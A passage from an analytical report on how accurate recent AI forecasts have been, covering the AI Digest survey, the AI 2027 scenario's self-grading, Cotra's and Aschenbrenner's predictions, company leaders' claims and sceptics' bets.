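Some of these outcomes are uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the test that forecasters were predicting scores on became a different one. Epoch AI also first recorded the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it upward, so the coverage in the table may refer to the original figure.

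The regression by Pimpale and colleagues also overestimated the best SWE-bench Verified score, with a forecast of 87%. Both forecasts were close to an apparent ceiling. All the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark solved 87% of the problems between them, so a single model would have had to solve as many as all of them combined to reach the regression's forecast.

### How o3 split the answers

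While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported a score of 24% on FrontierMath, where the record had been 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median of 40% was almost perfect because it combined these opposite errors.

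The survey's accuracy depended as much on the mix of early and late answers as on anyone's judgement. Of the 413 ranked forecasters in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its FrontierMath forecast would have counted as a serious underestimate.

The later group also started from too high a figure, the 24% from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI, whose results decided the question, measured at most about 19% for o3.

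### The revenue and Cybench errors

The two largest underestimates were on questions where the survey gave an outdated starting value. Respondents read that the best Cybench score was 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with o1. The starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 number for OpenAI, while Epoch AI puts combined revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion.

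Outdated starting values explain roughly half of the Cybench error and 40% of the revenue error, by a rough estimate. If respondents had added the same 27 points to a starting score of 45%, their Cybench forecast would have been 72%, 10 points too low instead of 20. If they had expected the same 3.4-fold growth from $6.4 billion, their revenue forecast would have been about $22 billion instead of $16 billion.

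Some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that would draw scrutiny of the dangers. Many assumed revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

Misreading the question was probably a smaller problem. Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is well above the total for the year. Of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly used annualized revenue and only two clearly used the yearly total. The other 22 explanations were too vague to tell which figure was used.

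### Public concern and OpenAI's risk ratings

The question on public concern used a monthly Gallup poll that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Respondents expected the share naming computers or technology to more than quadruple, but it rose by less than 50%. Some who forecast a share above 5% expected job losses and worry about AI safety to raise the share quickly.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The medians were 65% for model autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI stopped rating that risk in April 2025.

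The Brier score for the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Without the weapons question, it would have been 0.14. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved too, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked the risk. With so few questions, the organisers' decision about whether to resolve one of them determines whether the forecasts look good or poor.

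### Were the intervals well calibrated?

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly as many as should. For revenue, only 58% did, so those forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

The benchmark result is weaker evidence of calibration than it appears. Fewer than 40% of respondents to each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest. All the intervals on a question are also checked against a single outcome. If the best Cybench score had been 95% instead of 82%, many of the intervals that contained 82% would have missed.

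### Short and long timelines

Survey respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 generally forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. On the survey's scale for scoring forecasts, where higher is better and individuals ranged from about −6 to 2, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.39).

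Respondents who gave later dates for human-level machine intelligence forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who gave earlier dates. This undermines a naive reading noted by the AI Futures Project, that the world is roughly on track for the median date of 2030 because respondents were about right on benchmarks. The same argument would support the later dates too.

Good short-term forecasts are little help in choosing between long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. As Epoch AI explains, people can also agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how well those scores measure progress towards human-level AI.

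The same organisers ran a survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift over the whole year, and will add a second set of results from a similar group.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Few of the AI Digest respondents were senior researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, policy experts and technical staff at leading AI companies. The institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters.

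The experts' median forecast for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, the model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, 18 minutes short of the forecast with almost eight months to go. At the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, that gap would close in less than three weeks.

The question does not resolve until 31 December, but the median is very likely too low. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 4.5 months after Mythos Preview came out in April, it would reach about 11 or 12 hours by the end of the year. Even if it doubled every seven months, it would reach about seven hours. The final value may be hard to establish, because METR's suite, as it stood in May, probably could not measure horizons that long.

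### Do the errors run in one direction?

The table brings together the exercises with known or nearly known results.

| Exercise | Dates of the forecasts | Errors about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest, first year | August–September 2021 | Too low on three benchmarks, too high on one |
| Hypermind contest, second year | mid-2022 | Too low on MMLU, within range on MATH |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | Too low on all four questions |
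| AI Digest survey, benchmarks | November 2024–January 2025 | Too low on two, nearly exact on two, too high on one |
| AI Digest survey, other quantities | November 2024–January 2025 | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
| Expert panel, 80% horizon | for the end of 2026 | Very likely too low |

Most errors about capability are underestimates. However, the six rows provide less evidence than six independent results would, because MATH and MMLU appear in each of the first three. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest and the tournament were largely surprised by the same improvement in language models.

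A larger set of questions showed no such bias. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts about AI from Metaculus, and 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each outcome fell in the forecasters' probability distribution. If forecasters are unbiased and well calibrated, about a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of their distributions. If they consistently underestimate progress, outcomes should cluster near the top.

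Prieto found no evidence that the outcomes departed from an even spread. An earlier analysis had found weak, inconclusive signs of bias. A test on 69 questions could still miss a moderate bias, and pooling many kinds of question could hide bias if underestimates on one kind cancelled out overestimates on another.

The results are compatible if forecasters underestimate progress mainly on fast-moving tests of language models. In 2021 and 2022, forecasters predicting MATH scores had few earlier results to extrapolate from, and a single new model could raise the record sevenfold. Forecasters often overestimated quantities that moved slowly or depended on public attention, so adding a fixed correction for faster progress to every AI forecast would have made some of them worse.

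### Have the errors shrunk since 2024?

Forecasters have become much better at expecting large gains. In 2021 they predicted that the best MATH score would rise by about 6 points in a year, but it rose by 43, so they foresaw 13% of the gain. The next table shows the same calculation for the AI Digest survey.

| Benchmark | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Share foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 27 points | 47 points | 57% |
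| OSWorld | 35.5 points | 48.1 points | 74% |
| RE-Bench | 0.50 | 0.53 | 94% |
| FrontierMath | 38 points | 38.7 points | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33 points | 25.9 points | 127% |

It is less clear that the errors shrank. Forecasts were off by an average of 13.5 points on the four Hypermind benchmarks for June 2022, and by 10 points on the four AI Digest benchmarks scored in percentages. Without MATH, the 2022 average falls to 5.5 points, which is lower than the later AI Digest survey's. The comparison is also rough because two of the Hypermind benchmarks tested vision, where progress was slower.

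Different people answered different questions in these exercises, so no one can be sure that forecasters as a group have learned. Repeating a survey only partly solves this problem. AI Impacts asked AI researchers identically worded questions in 2016 and 2022, but only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

The AI Digest survey may also have been more accurate because it covered about one year, while parts of the 2022 tournament covered almost three. But the first Hypermind forecasts covered less than a year and were badly wrong about MATH. Prieto also found no strong evidence that Metaculus forecasts were less accurate at about two years than at under one.

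Forecasts for 2026 are another reason to doubt that the improvement will last. The panel's median was low, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that an individual forecast of the 50% horizon, made in January 2026, already looked clearly too conservative by early March. The forecasts for 2025 may have done well partly because progress that year happened to match what this unusually optimistic group expected.

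### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over to economic effects?

As a group, respondents to the AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks, but their estimate of revenue was off by a factor of 1.9 and their estimate of public concern was off by a factor of 3.2 in the opposite direction. A forecaster could not have corrected both errors by assuming that the world would react to AI faster or more slowly than expected.

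Epoch AI suggests that respondents had less good data to extrapolate from for these questions than for benchmarks. Revenue also depends on prices, how many customers sign up and how much computing power a company can spare to serve them, none of which is determined by a model's test score.

Epoch AI cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. Revenue is evidence against the claim about usefulness, because it grew faster than even this optimistic group expected. But revenue measures what customers pay, and a company could misjudge how much it benefits, as the developers in METR's trial did.

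One revenue figure from one year can't show whether people who forecast benchmarks well are also better than others at forecasting economic effects. To find out, researchers would need to score the same people on several economic quantities, such as revenue, prices, hours saved and employment, over several years. Until then, a forecaster's good record on benchmarks is a weak reason to trust their forecast of jobs or output.

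## How accurate were scenarios and individual forecasters?

A survey's median can be accurate because its respondents' errors cancel out, as they did on FrontierMath. People who publish a scenario or forecast under their own name don't have this advantage, but they usually explain their reasoning, so readers can see which part of it was wrong.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that builds agents that speed up its own research, until superhuman AI arrives during 2027. That November they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario was therefore always faster than their median forecasts.

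*AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 companies would market agents as personal assistants but few people would use them, while coding agents would begin to change programming. Agents would be unreliable, and the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain ends 2025 with a public model trained with 10²⁷ operations, 50 times as many as GPT-4, and its competitors are three to nine months behind.

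The table compares four of the numerical predictions with what happened. The 2025 outcomes come from the AI Futures Project's review of its own predictions, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The September 2026 comparison comes from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
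| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The authors' review lists annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company at the end of 2026. Revenue has already passed $55 billion. The valuation is probably still below $2.5 trillion, since Anthropic hoped for $1.4 trillion when it prepared to sell shares in late 2026.

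### How the authors calculate a "pace of progress"

The authors convert each result into a pace, where 1 means that reality is on the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In its simplest form:

pace = time taken in the scenario / time taken in reality

In the scenario, the leading AI company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six to seven months after. Progress on this measure was therefore between 28% and 49% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which days in those months are used. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the figure at 44% in a comment on Second Thoughts.

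For a prediction that has not come true yet, pace has to be calculated differently, by dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, but it rose only 2.5. If the predicted rise is assumed to be steady, progress was about 19% as fast as predicted.

The authors then used the overall pace to lengthen the rest of the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, the rapid takeoff to superintelligence ends in December 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would end after about 51 months, in mid-2029. The authors moved the end to mid-2030 because they also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

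This calculation assumes that real progress will keep lagging the scenario by the same proportion. But most of the dramatic change in *AI 2027* comes in its last year, when AI speeds up research. If that feedback is weaker than forecast, the later events could be delayed by much more than the earlier ones, or might not happen at all.

### The grade of about 65% for 2025

In February 2026 the authors concluded that progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The results varied widely by category.

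| Category | Authors' finding in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | slightly ahead |
| 80% time horizon | 104% or 66% of the predicted pace |
| Compute | mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| Valuation | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified | surprisingly slow |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 17% |

The time horizon has two grades because the published graph contained an error. METR's measurements were on pace with a central run of the April 2025 model but well behind the line on the graph. The lower grade, based on the graph, is a fairer score of the published forecast because readers saw the graph, but the higher grade is better evidence about the model.

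The 17% for research speed-up can be misread as slow growth. In the same discussion on Second Thoughts, Daniel Kokotajlo explains that the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Suppose, as an invented example, that they had originally put the speed-up at 1.3 times in April 2025 and predicted 1.6 times by February 2026. They later revise the starting value to 1.1 and estimate 1.35 for February. Measured from the original starting value, the speed-up has grown by 0.05 instead of 0.3, which is 17% of the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected value, it has grown by 0.25, or 83% of the predicted pace, so most of the shortfall in this example comes from the original starting estimate being too high.

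The overall grade also depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, but the mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, and if all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged 53%. The graders reasonably preferred to average by category, because they consider compute less informative about progress than what AI systems can do with it.

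The authors judged the descriptive predictions about agents broadly accurate. They judged the prediction about OpenBrain's lead wrong, because they estimated that the top American companies were at most two months apart.

### The grade of about 75% in August 2026

In August the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% as a single figure. The rise partly reflects changes in valuations, which had caught up with the scenario by spring, according to Lifland, and in revenue, which had moved further ahead of it.

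But the authors had also changed which predictions they counted. Dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, would raise the average, while dropping the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly been on pace, would probably lower it. So the ten-point improvement doesn't measure how much progress sped up between February and August.

The largest error was in the forecast of public concern about AI. The forecasters had predicted that concern would grow, but the survey they chose to measure it showed no change. They thought AI had become more prominent and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. They may be right, but switching measures would change the criterion after the result was known.

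AI 2027's authors considered its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. They called the mid-2026 section more of a miss because, as far as they knew, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects and given them priority for computing power. They also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the level of security that OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, has by then. The scenario was about right that Chinese models would trail by six months, since the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about seven months.

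### What outsiders made of the scenario

The authors chose which predictions to grade and how to weight them, and they judged some of the outcomes themselves. Nobody can directly observe how much AI research has sped up, so the grade for that prediction compares their 2026 guess with their 2025 one. But they published their spreadsheet and pointed out their own mistakes, which makes the grading easier to check.

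Outside reviewers differ mainly in which metric they treat as decisive. Second Thoughts argued that research speed-up was the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% figure mostly reflected things less directly related to real-world ability, such as test scores and data centres. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. His revenue comparison is independent, but he relies on the authors' own figure of 70–90% for the overall pace.

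Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (April 2026) supports the predictions about agents. It reports that coding and research agents had improved enormously, while OpenAI's and Perplexity's browsers with built-in agents struggled to attract users. A trial of shopping at Walmart through ChatGPT also had disappointing results.

Some early criticism has held up poorly. *Comments on "AI 2027"* called the scenario's figure of $140 billion in revenue for OpenAI in 2027 implausible, partly because OpenAI did not expect more than $125 billion until 2029. By September 2026, the leading company's revenue was about 70% above the scenario's figure for that month.

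FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had helped with the AI 2027 scenario's timeline but expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long. Its *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025) argued that most companies were pursuing consumer products, and that only Anthropic was concentrating on agents to speed up its own research. That was a fair reading in October 2025, but a year later OpenAI's researchers were each using thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day.

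Other objections concern the gap between test results and real-world performance. The risk specialist Malcolm Murray said that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen, and that real-world inertia would delay wholesale change, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a Guardian article. Naam likewise argues that the tasks in workplace records from OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the scenario's.

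A reader of Second Thoughts argued that *AI 2027* contains two stories. In the first, AI improves steadily until early 2027, and in the second, it abruptly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions in the first story are weak evidence for the second. Responding to a similar claim in the essay, Lifland said there should be plenty of evidence before then, if people make a point of looking for it.

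### Two tests of the scenario in late 2026

The time horizon already provides some of that evidence. The central run that METR's data matched in February 2026 reaches an 80% horizon of about three work-weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that METR's November update puts the horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about one work-week. If that is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is a tenth to a quarter of it, as in METR's earlier data, then the 80% horizon is 4 to 10 hours.

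The metric would have to double at least 3.6 times by 31 December to reach 120 hours, which would take about 13 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. It was on pace in February but is very likely to end the year far behind. The central run grows faster than exponentially, so it stayed close to an ordinary exponential at first and then rose above it.

By contrast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that research speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. After METR's investigation at Anthropic, they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's central estimates imply a pace of 2 with AI's help and 1.2 without it (2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7). The result was a large surprise to Lifland and colleagues, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up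 this large by November at under 4%.

Whether the scenario was too slow depends on the disputed doubling. The scenario projects that AI software research will be going 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. If compute and software contribute equally to progress, that raises the overall pace to about 1.45 times. METR's central estimate is higher. Toby Ord reads the data as showing that Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, which implies a lower speed-up from AI of about 1.3 times.

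### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that it reads like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he had an interest in Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster.

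Its clearest successes were predicting the rise of chatbots, training runs costing more than $100 million and sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips. It overestimated the effect of propaganda, which Kokotajlo has acknowledged "hasn't been as effective as feared". The size of that error is hard to judge because nobody agreed on a measure of persuasion or political division in 2021. Alexander's overall verdict has the same weakness, since he does not specify how garbled a history could be and still count as reasonable.

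Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. His main forecast was that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each keep growing about 3.2-fold a year, so effective compute would grow about tenfold a year. The table shows how the essay's claims had fared by late 2026.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | roughly right |
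| Spending on data centres rises towards a trillion dollars | right so far, and faster than he expected |
| Openly available models fall far behind | wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | not yet due |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | not yet due |
| AI outpaces college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | depends on the test |
| AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | depends on whose revenue counts |

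The mistaken forecast about open models bears on the essay's argument for secrecy. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard their methods and models closely because he thought this would preserve an American lead, but open models have stayed within months of the leading closed ones. A lead of a few months would be a weak basis for his policy, even if he meant only the very best models, which are still closed.

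The claims in the last two rows sound precise but are hard to grade. GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on GDPval, which compares AI with experienced professionals, so AI had outpaced most graduates on that test, but not on whole freelance projects or unsupervised research. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion a year in revenue by July 2026, but neither company had reached it alone.

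Aschenbrenner's most quoted statement was that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". The statement gives no probability, so reaching the end of 2027 without AGI would not prove it wrong.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra answered the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024. In a review for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark, somewhat too high on public concern, and far too low on revenue. The exception among the benchmarks was FrontierMath, where o3's result came out a week after she answered.

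She forecast that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be about $17 billion, but it was about $30.5 billion. Much of this error came from the survey's outdated starting value. With the corrected value, the same growth would have given about $24 billion.

In January 2026 she published new forecasts with medians and, for most quantities, 20th and 80th percentiles.

| Quantity at the end of 2026 | Median | 20th–80th percentile | Latest known value |
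|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% horizon reported by METR | 24 hours | 15–40 hours | about 40 hours |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | none given | 167 in September |
| Combined annualized revenue of the three companies | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | $100 billion in July, without xAI |

She based her horizon forecast on the past trend. The best model had a horizon of just under five hours, and the horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year. That implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, which she raised to 24 in case the faster recent pace continued. Within two months, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that agents would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure a horizon that long.

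METR's November update supports the first half of that correction. The measured time horizon, about 40 hours, is already near her 80th percentile, with several weeks of the year left. The comparison isn't exact, because the update used a suite with much longer tasks than the one she had in mind. When METR changed its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. If the November change inflated the results by as much, 40 hours would be about 26 hours on the old suite, still above her median. She had also expected METR to need new tasks and had decided not to adjust for them.

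Her guess of more than 100 hours may turn out too high. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours when it came out in early September, and the longest horizon of any model doubles every 3.6 months, the best model would reach about 86 hours by the end of December. METR's measurements are so uncertain at this length that the result could easily fall on either side of 100 hours.

The other two forecasts look closer. At its recent pace, the Epoch index would end the year around 171, two points above her median. Revenue will probably exceed $110 billion, since OpenAI and Anthropic had five more months to grow after July, but it may well stay within her range.

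### Her ten predictions about tasks

Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she thought it had about a 20% chance of doing. She scored these forecasts in Planned Obsolescence in August.

| Area | 80% chance | Status in August | 20% chance | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | not done |
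| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | done | Write a paper for a top journal from scratch | arguably done |

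She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But the counts so far are close to her probabilities. Three of the five tasks she rated likely were done or probably done, as was at most one of the five she rated unlikely. If the year ends with four of the likely tasks and one of the unlikely ones done, her probabilities will have been perfectly calibrated on this small set, with a Brier score of 0.16.

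Whether AI agents exceeded Cotra's prediction about a mathematics paper depends largely on its wording. Agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra on X that they doubted the agents could explain the work well enough to write the papers. Cotra judged that the agents had exceeded the prediction in spirit, because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

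This exercise provides limited evidence for two reasons. Cotra used AI models for much of the scoring, and their results for the birthday party conflicted. She also chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she notes makes them easier for AI. Agents had made the least visible progress on the wedding, which needs months of negotiation with other people.

### What company leaders said

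In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies". The word "may" makes the statement impossible to refute. If it is read as a prediction, the part about joining the workforce came true in programming. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year after three months of very rapid growth.

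The second half of Altman's forecast, that agents would change companies' output, has much less support. Companies bought agents in 2025, but a purchase does not show that their output changed, and METR's developer trial early that year found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Altman did not say how to measure output, so people could defend opposite conclusions about whether he was right.

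In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He did not specify whose code he meant. The first prediction was due by September 2025 and the second by March 2026.

There is no sign that AI was writing 90% of code across the software industry by September 2025. The forecast has the most support at the forecaster's own company, Anthropic, but the evidence there conflicts. Observer quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share of merged code written by Claude at more than 80% in May 2026. By that measure, even Anthropic had not clearly reached 90% eight months after the deadline.

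Amodei was right about the direction but too early, though not by many years. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests reading "in six months" in such claims as "in six to 18 months". The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to the share of work it does, because an engineer may type none of the code but still decide what to build, review the result and ask for changes.

In January 2026 Amodei made a broader forecast at Davos. According to Observer, he projected that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months, or by January 2027 at the latest. OpenAI's October records suggest that the company will miss that deadline, since its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, although research tasks differ from ordinary software engineering.

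### Andrej Karpathy's decade of agents

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known opposing forecast. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel on 17 October 2025, he rejected the label "year of agents" and spoke instead of a "decade of agents", because he thought it would take that long to make them actually work. FutureSearch quotes him as saying there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry".

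In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 20% of his own coding through agents in November to about 80% in December. This counts against reading the forecast as a claim that agents would be of little use for years. But the forecast was about agents that work like dependable employees, and the change in his coding doesn't refute that, because an agent can write most of a programmer's code and still need the programmer to correct it throughout the day.

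Karpathy's forecast runs until about 2035 and sets no earlier milestones, so a single year of fast or slow progress can't show whether it is right. He could have made it easier to score by naming, for example, a job that agents would still be unable to do unsupervised in 2030.

### The State of AI Report's 69 forecasts

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has a much longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them. The report counts 33 of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partly right prediction counts as half.

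The latest set of predictions was among the weakest, with two right, five partly right and three wrong. With half credit for partly right predictions, the authors did best on what AI companies and their customers would do, scoring 75%. They scored 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. Geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, so one more hit in place of a miss would have raised either score to 63%.

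The authors grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the "partly right" verdicts. They don't state probabilities, so we can't tell from the hit rate how well calibrated they are. A 48% hit rate would be poor for events that were likely but impressive for events with a 20% chance. The authors say that most of their predictions were of unlikely events, such as a particular merger collapsing.

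Many of their failed predictions came true later. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade conflict between the United States and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Their 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training one model also failed within its year but came true later. They underestimated investment in humanoid robots, which they wrongly expected to fade.

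### The direction of the errors

The table leaves out the State of AI Report, because hit rates do not show which way its authors erred.

| Forecast | Benchmarks and horizons | Deployment | Revenue | Politics and public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Too high on SWE-bench Verified, very likely too high on the 2026 horizon | About right on agents, disputed on research speed-up | Too low | Too fast |
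| *Situational Awareness* | About right on effective compute | Wrong about open models | Depends on the reading | Not yet due |
| Cotra for 2025 | Mostly too high | None scored | Too low | Somewhat too high |
| Cotra for 2026 | Horizon too low | About right so far | Probably too low | Not yet due |
| Amodei on code | None | Too early | None | None |

Forecasters erred about capability in both directions. Cotra overestimated most benchmark scores for 2025, then underestimated the time horizon for 2026. Todd writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster pace continued, so those forecasts were too slow. A forecast between two trends may be sensible when it's unclear which will continue, but it will tend to be wrong about the pace either way.

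Revenue errors were more consistent. *AI 2027*, its critic and Cotra all forecast less revenue than the companies earned, although they disagreed about how powerful AI would become. Todd may be an exception, since his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 could be too high.

Political forecasts mostly predicted more change, and sooner, than occurred. Public concern grew less than *AI 2027* and Cotra predicted, and China had not reorganised its AI industry by mid-2026. A government's response depends on a few people's decisions and on what else demands their attention, so trends in AI capability are little help in predicting when a government will act.

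Because of these differences, applying a single pace to a whole scenario can improve some of its forecasts and worsen others. Slowing *AI 2027* to 75% of its speed would make its date for China's response more accurate, but would also lower its revenue forecast for September 2026, which was already $27 billion too low.

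## Why are predictions of what AI will not do so often overturned?

AI sceptics often predict that some ability will stay beyond language models for years, for decades or for good. Several well-known predictions of this kind failed within three years, and people often cite them to dismiss any claim about AI's limits. Whether that is fair depends on exactly what the sceptics said and how many similar claims have held up.

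### An object on a table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun* that training a machine purely on text cannot make it intelligent. He gave the example of an object on a table. When someone pushes the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text, even a future "GPT 5000", was "never gonna learn about this".

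Today's chatbots answer LeCun's question correctly, but that isn't a fair test, because many of them also learn from images and any of them could have learned the answer from the interview transcript. A fairer test would give a text-only model new questions, such as what happens to a coin on a playing card when someone flicks the card away. Text-only models generally answer informal questions like this correctly, so LeCun was wrong about his example. His wider claim about text is still disputed, and there is no agreed test for it.

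In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun said that AI systems "can't learn to clear out the dinner table" and fill the dishwasher the way a 10-year-old can. His claim is about how easily a machine learns, so a robot that loads a dishwasher after thousands of hours of training would not refute it.

### An economics exam

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his labour economics exam in January 2023, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D, according to Matthew Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He bet Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent exams by 30 January 2029. Caplan had a strong betting record, as the headline of The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he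 made on the future* (2023) indicates.

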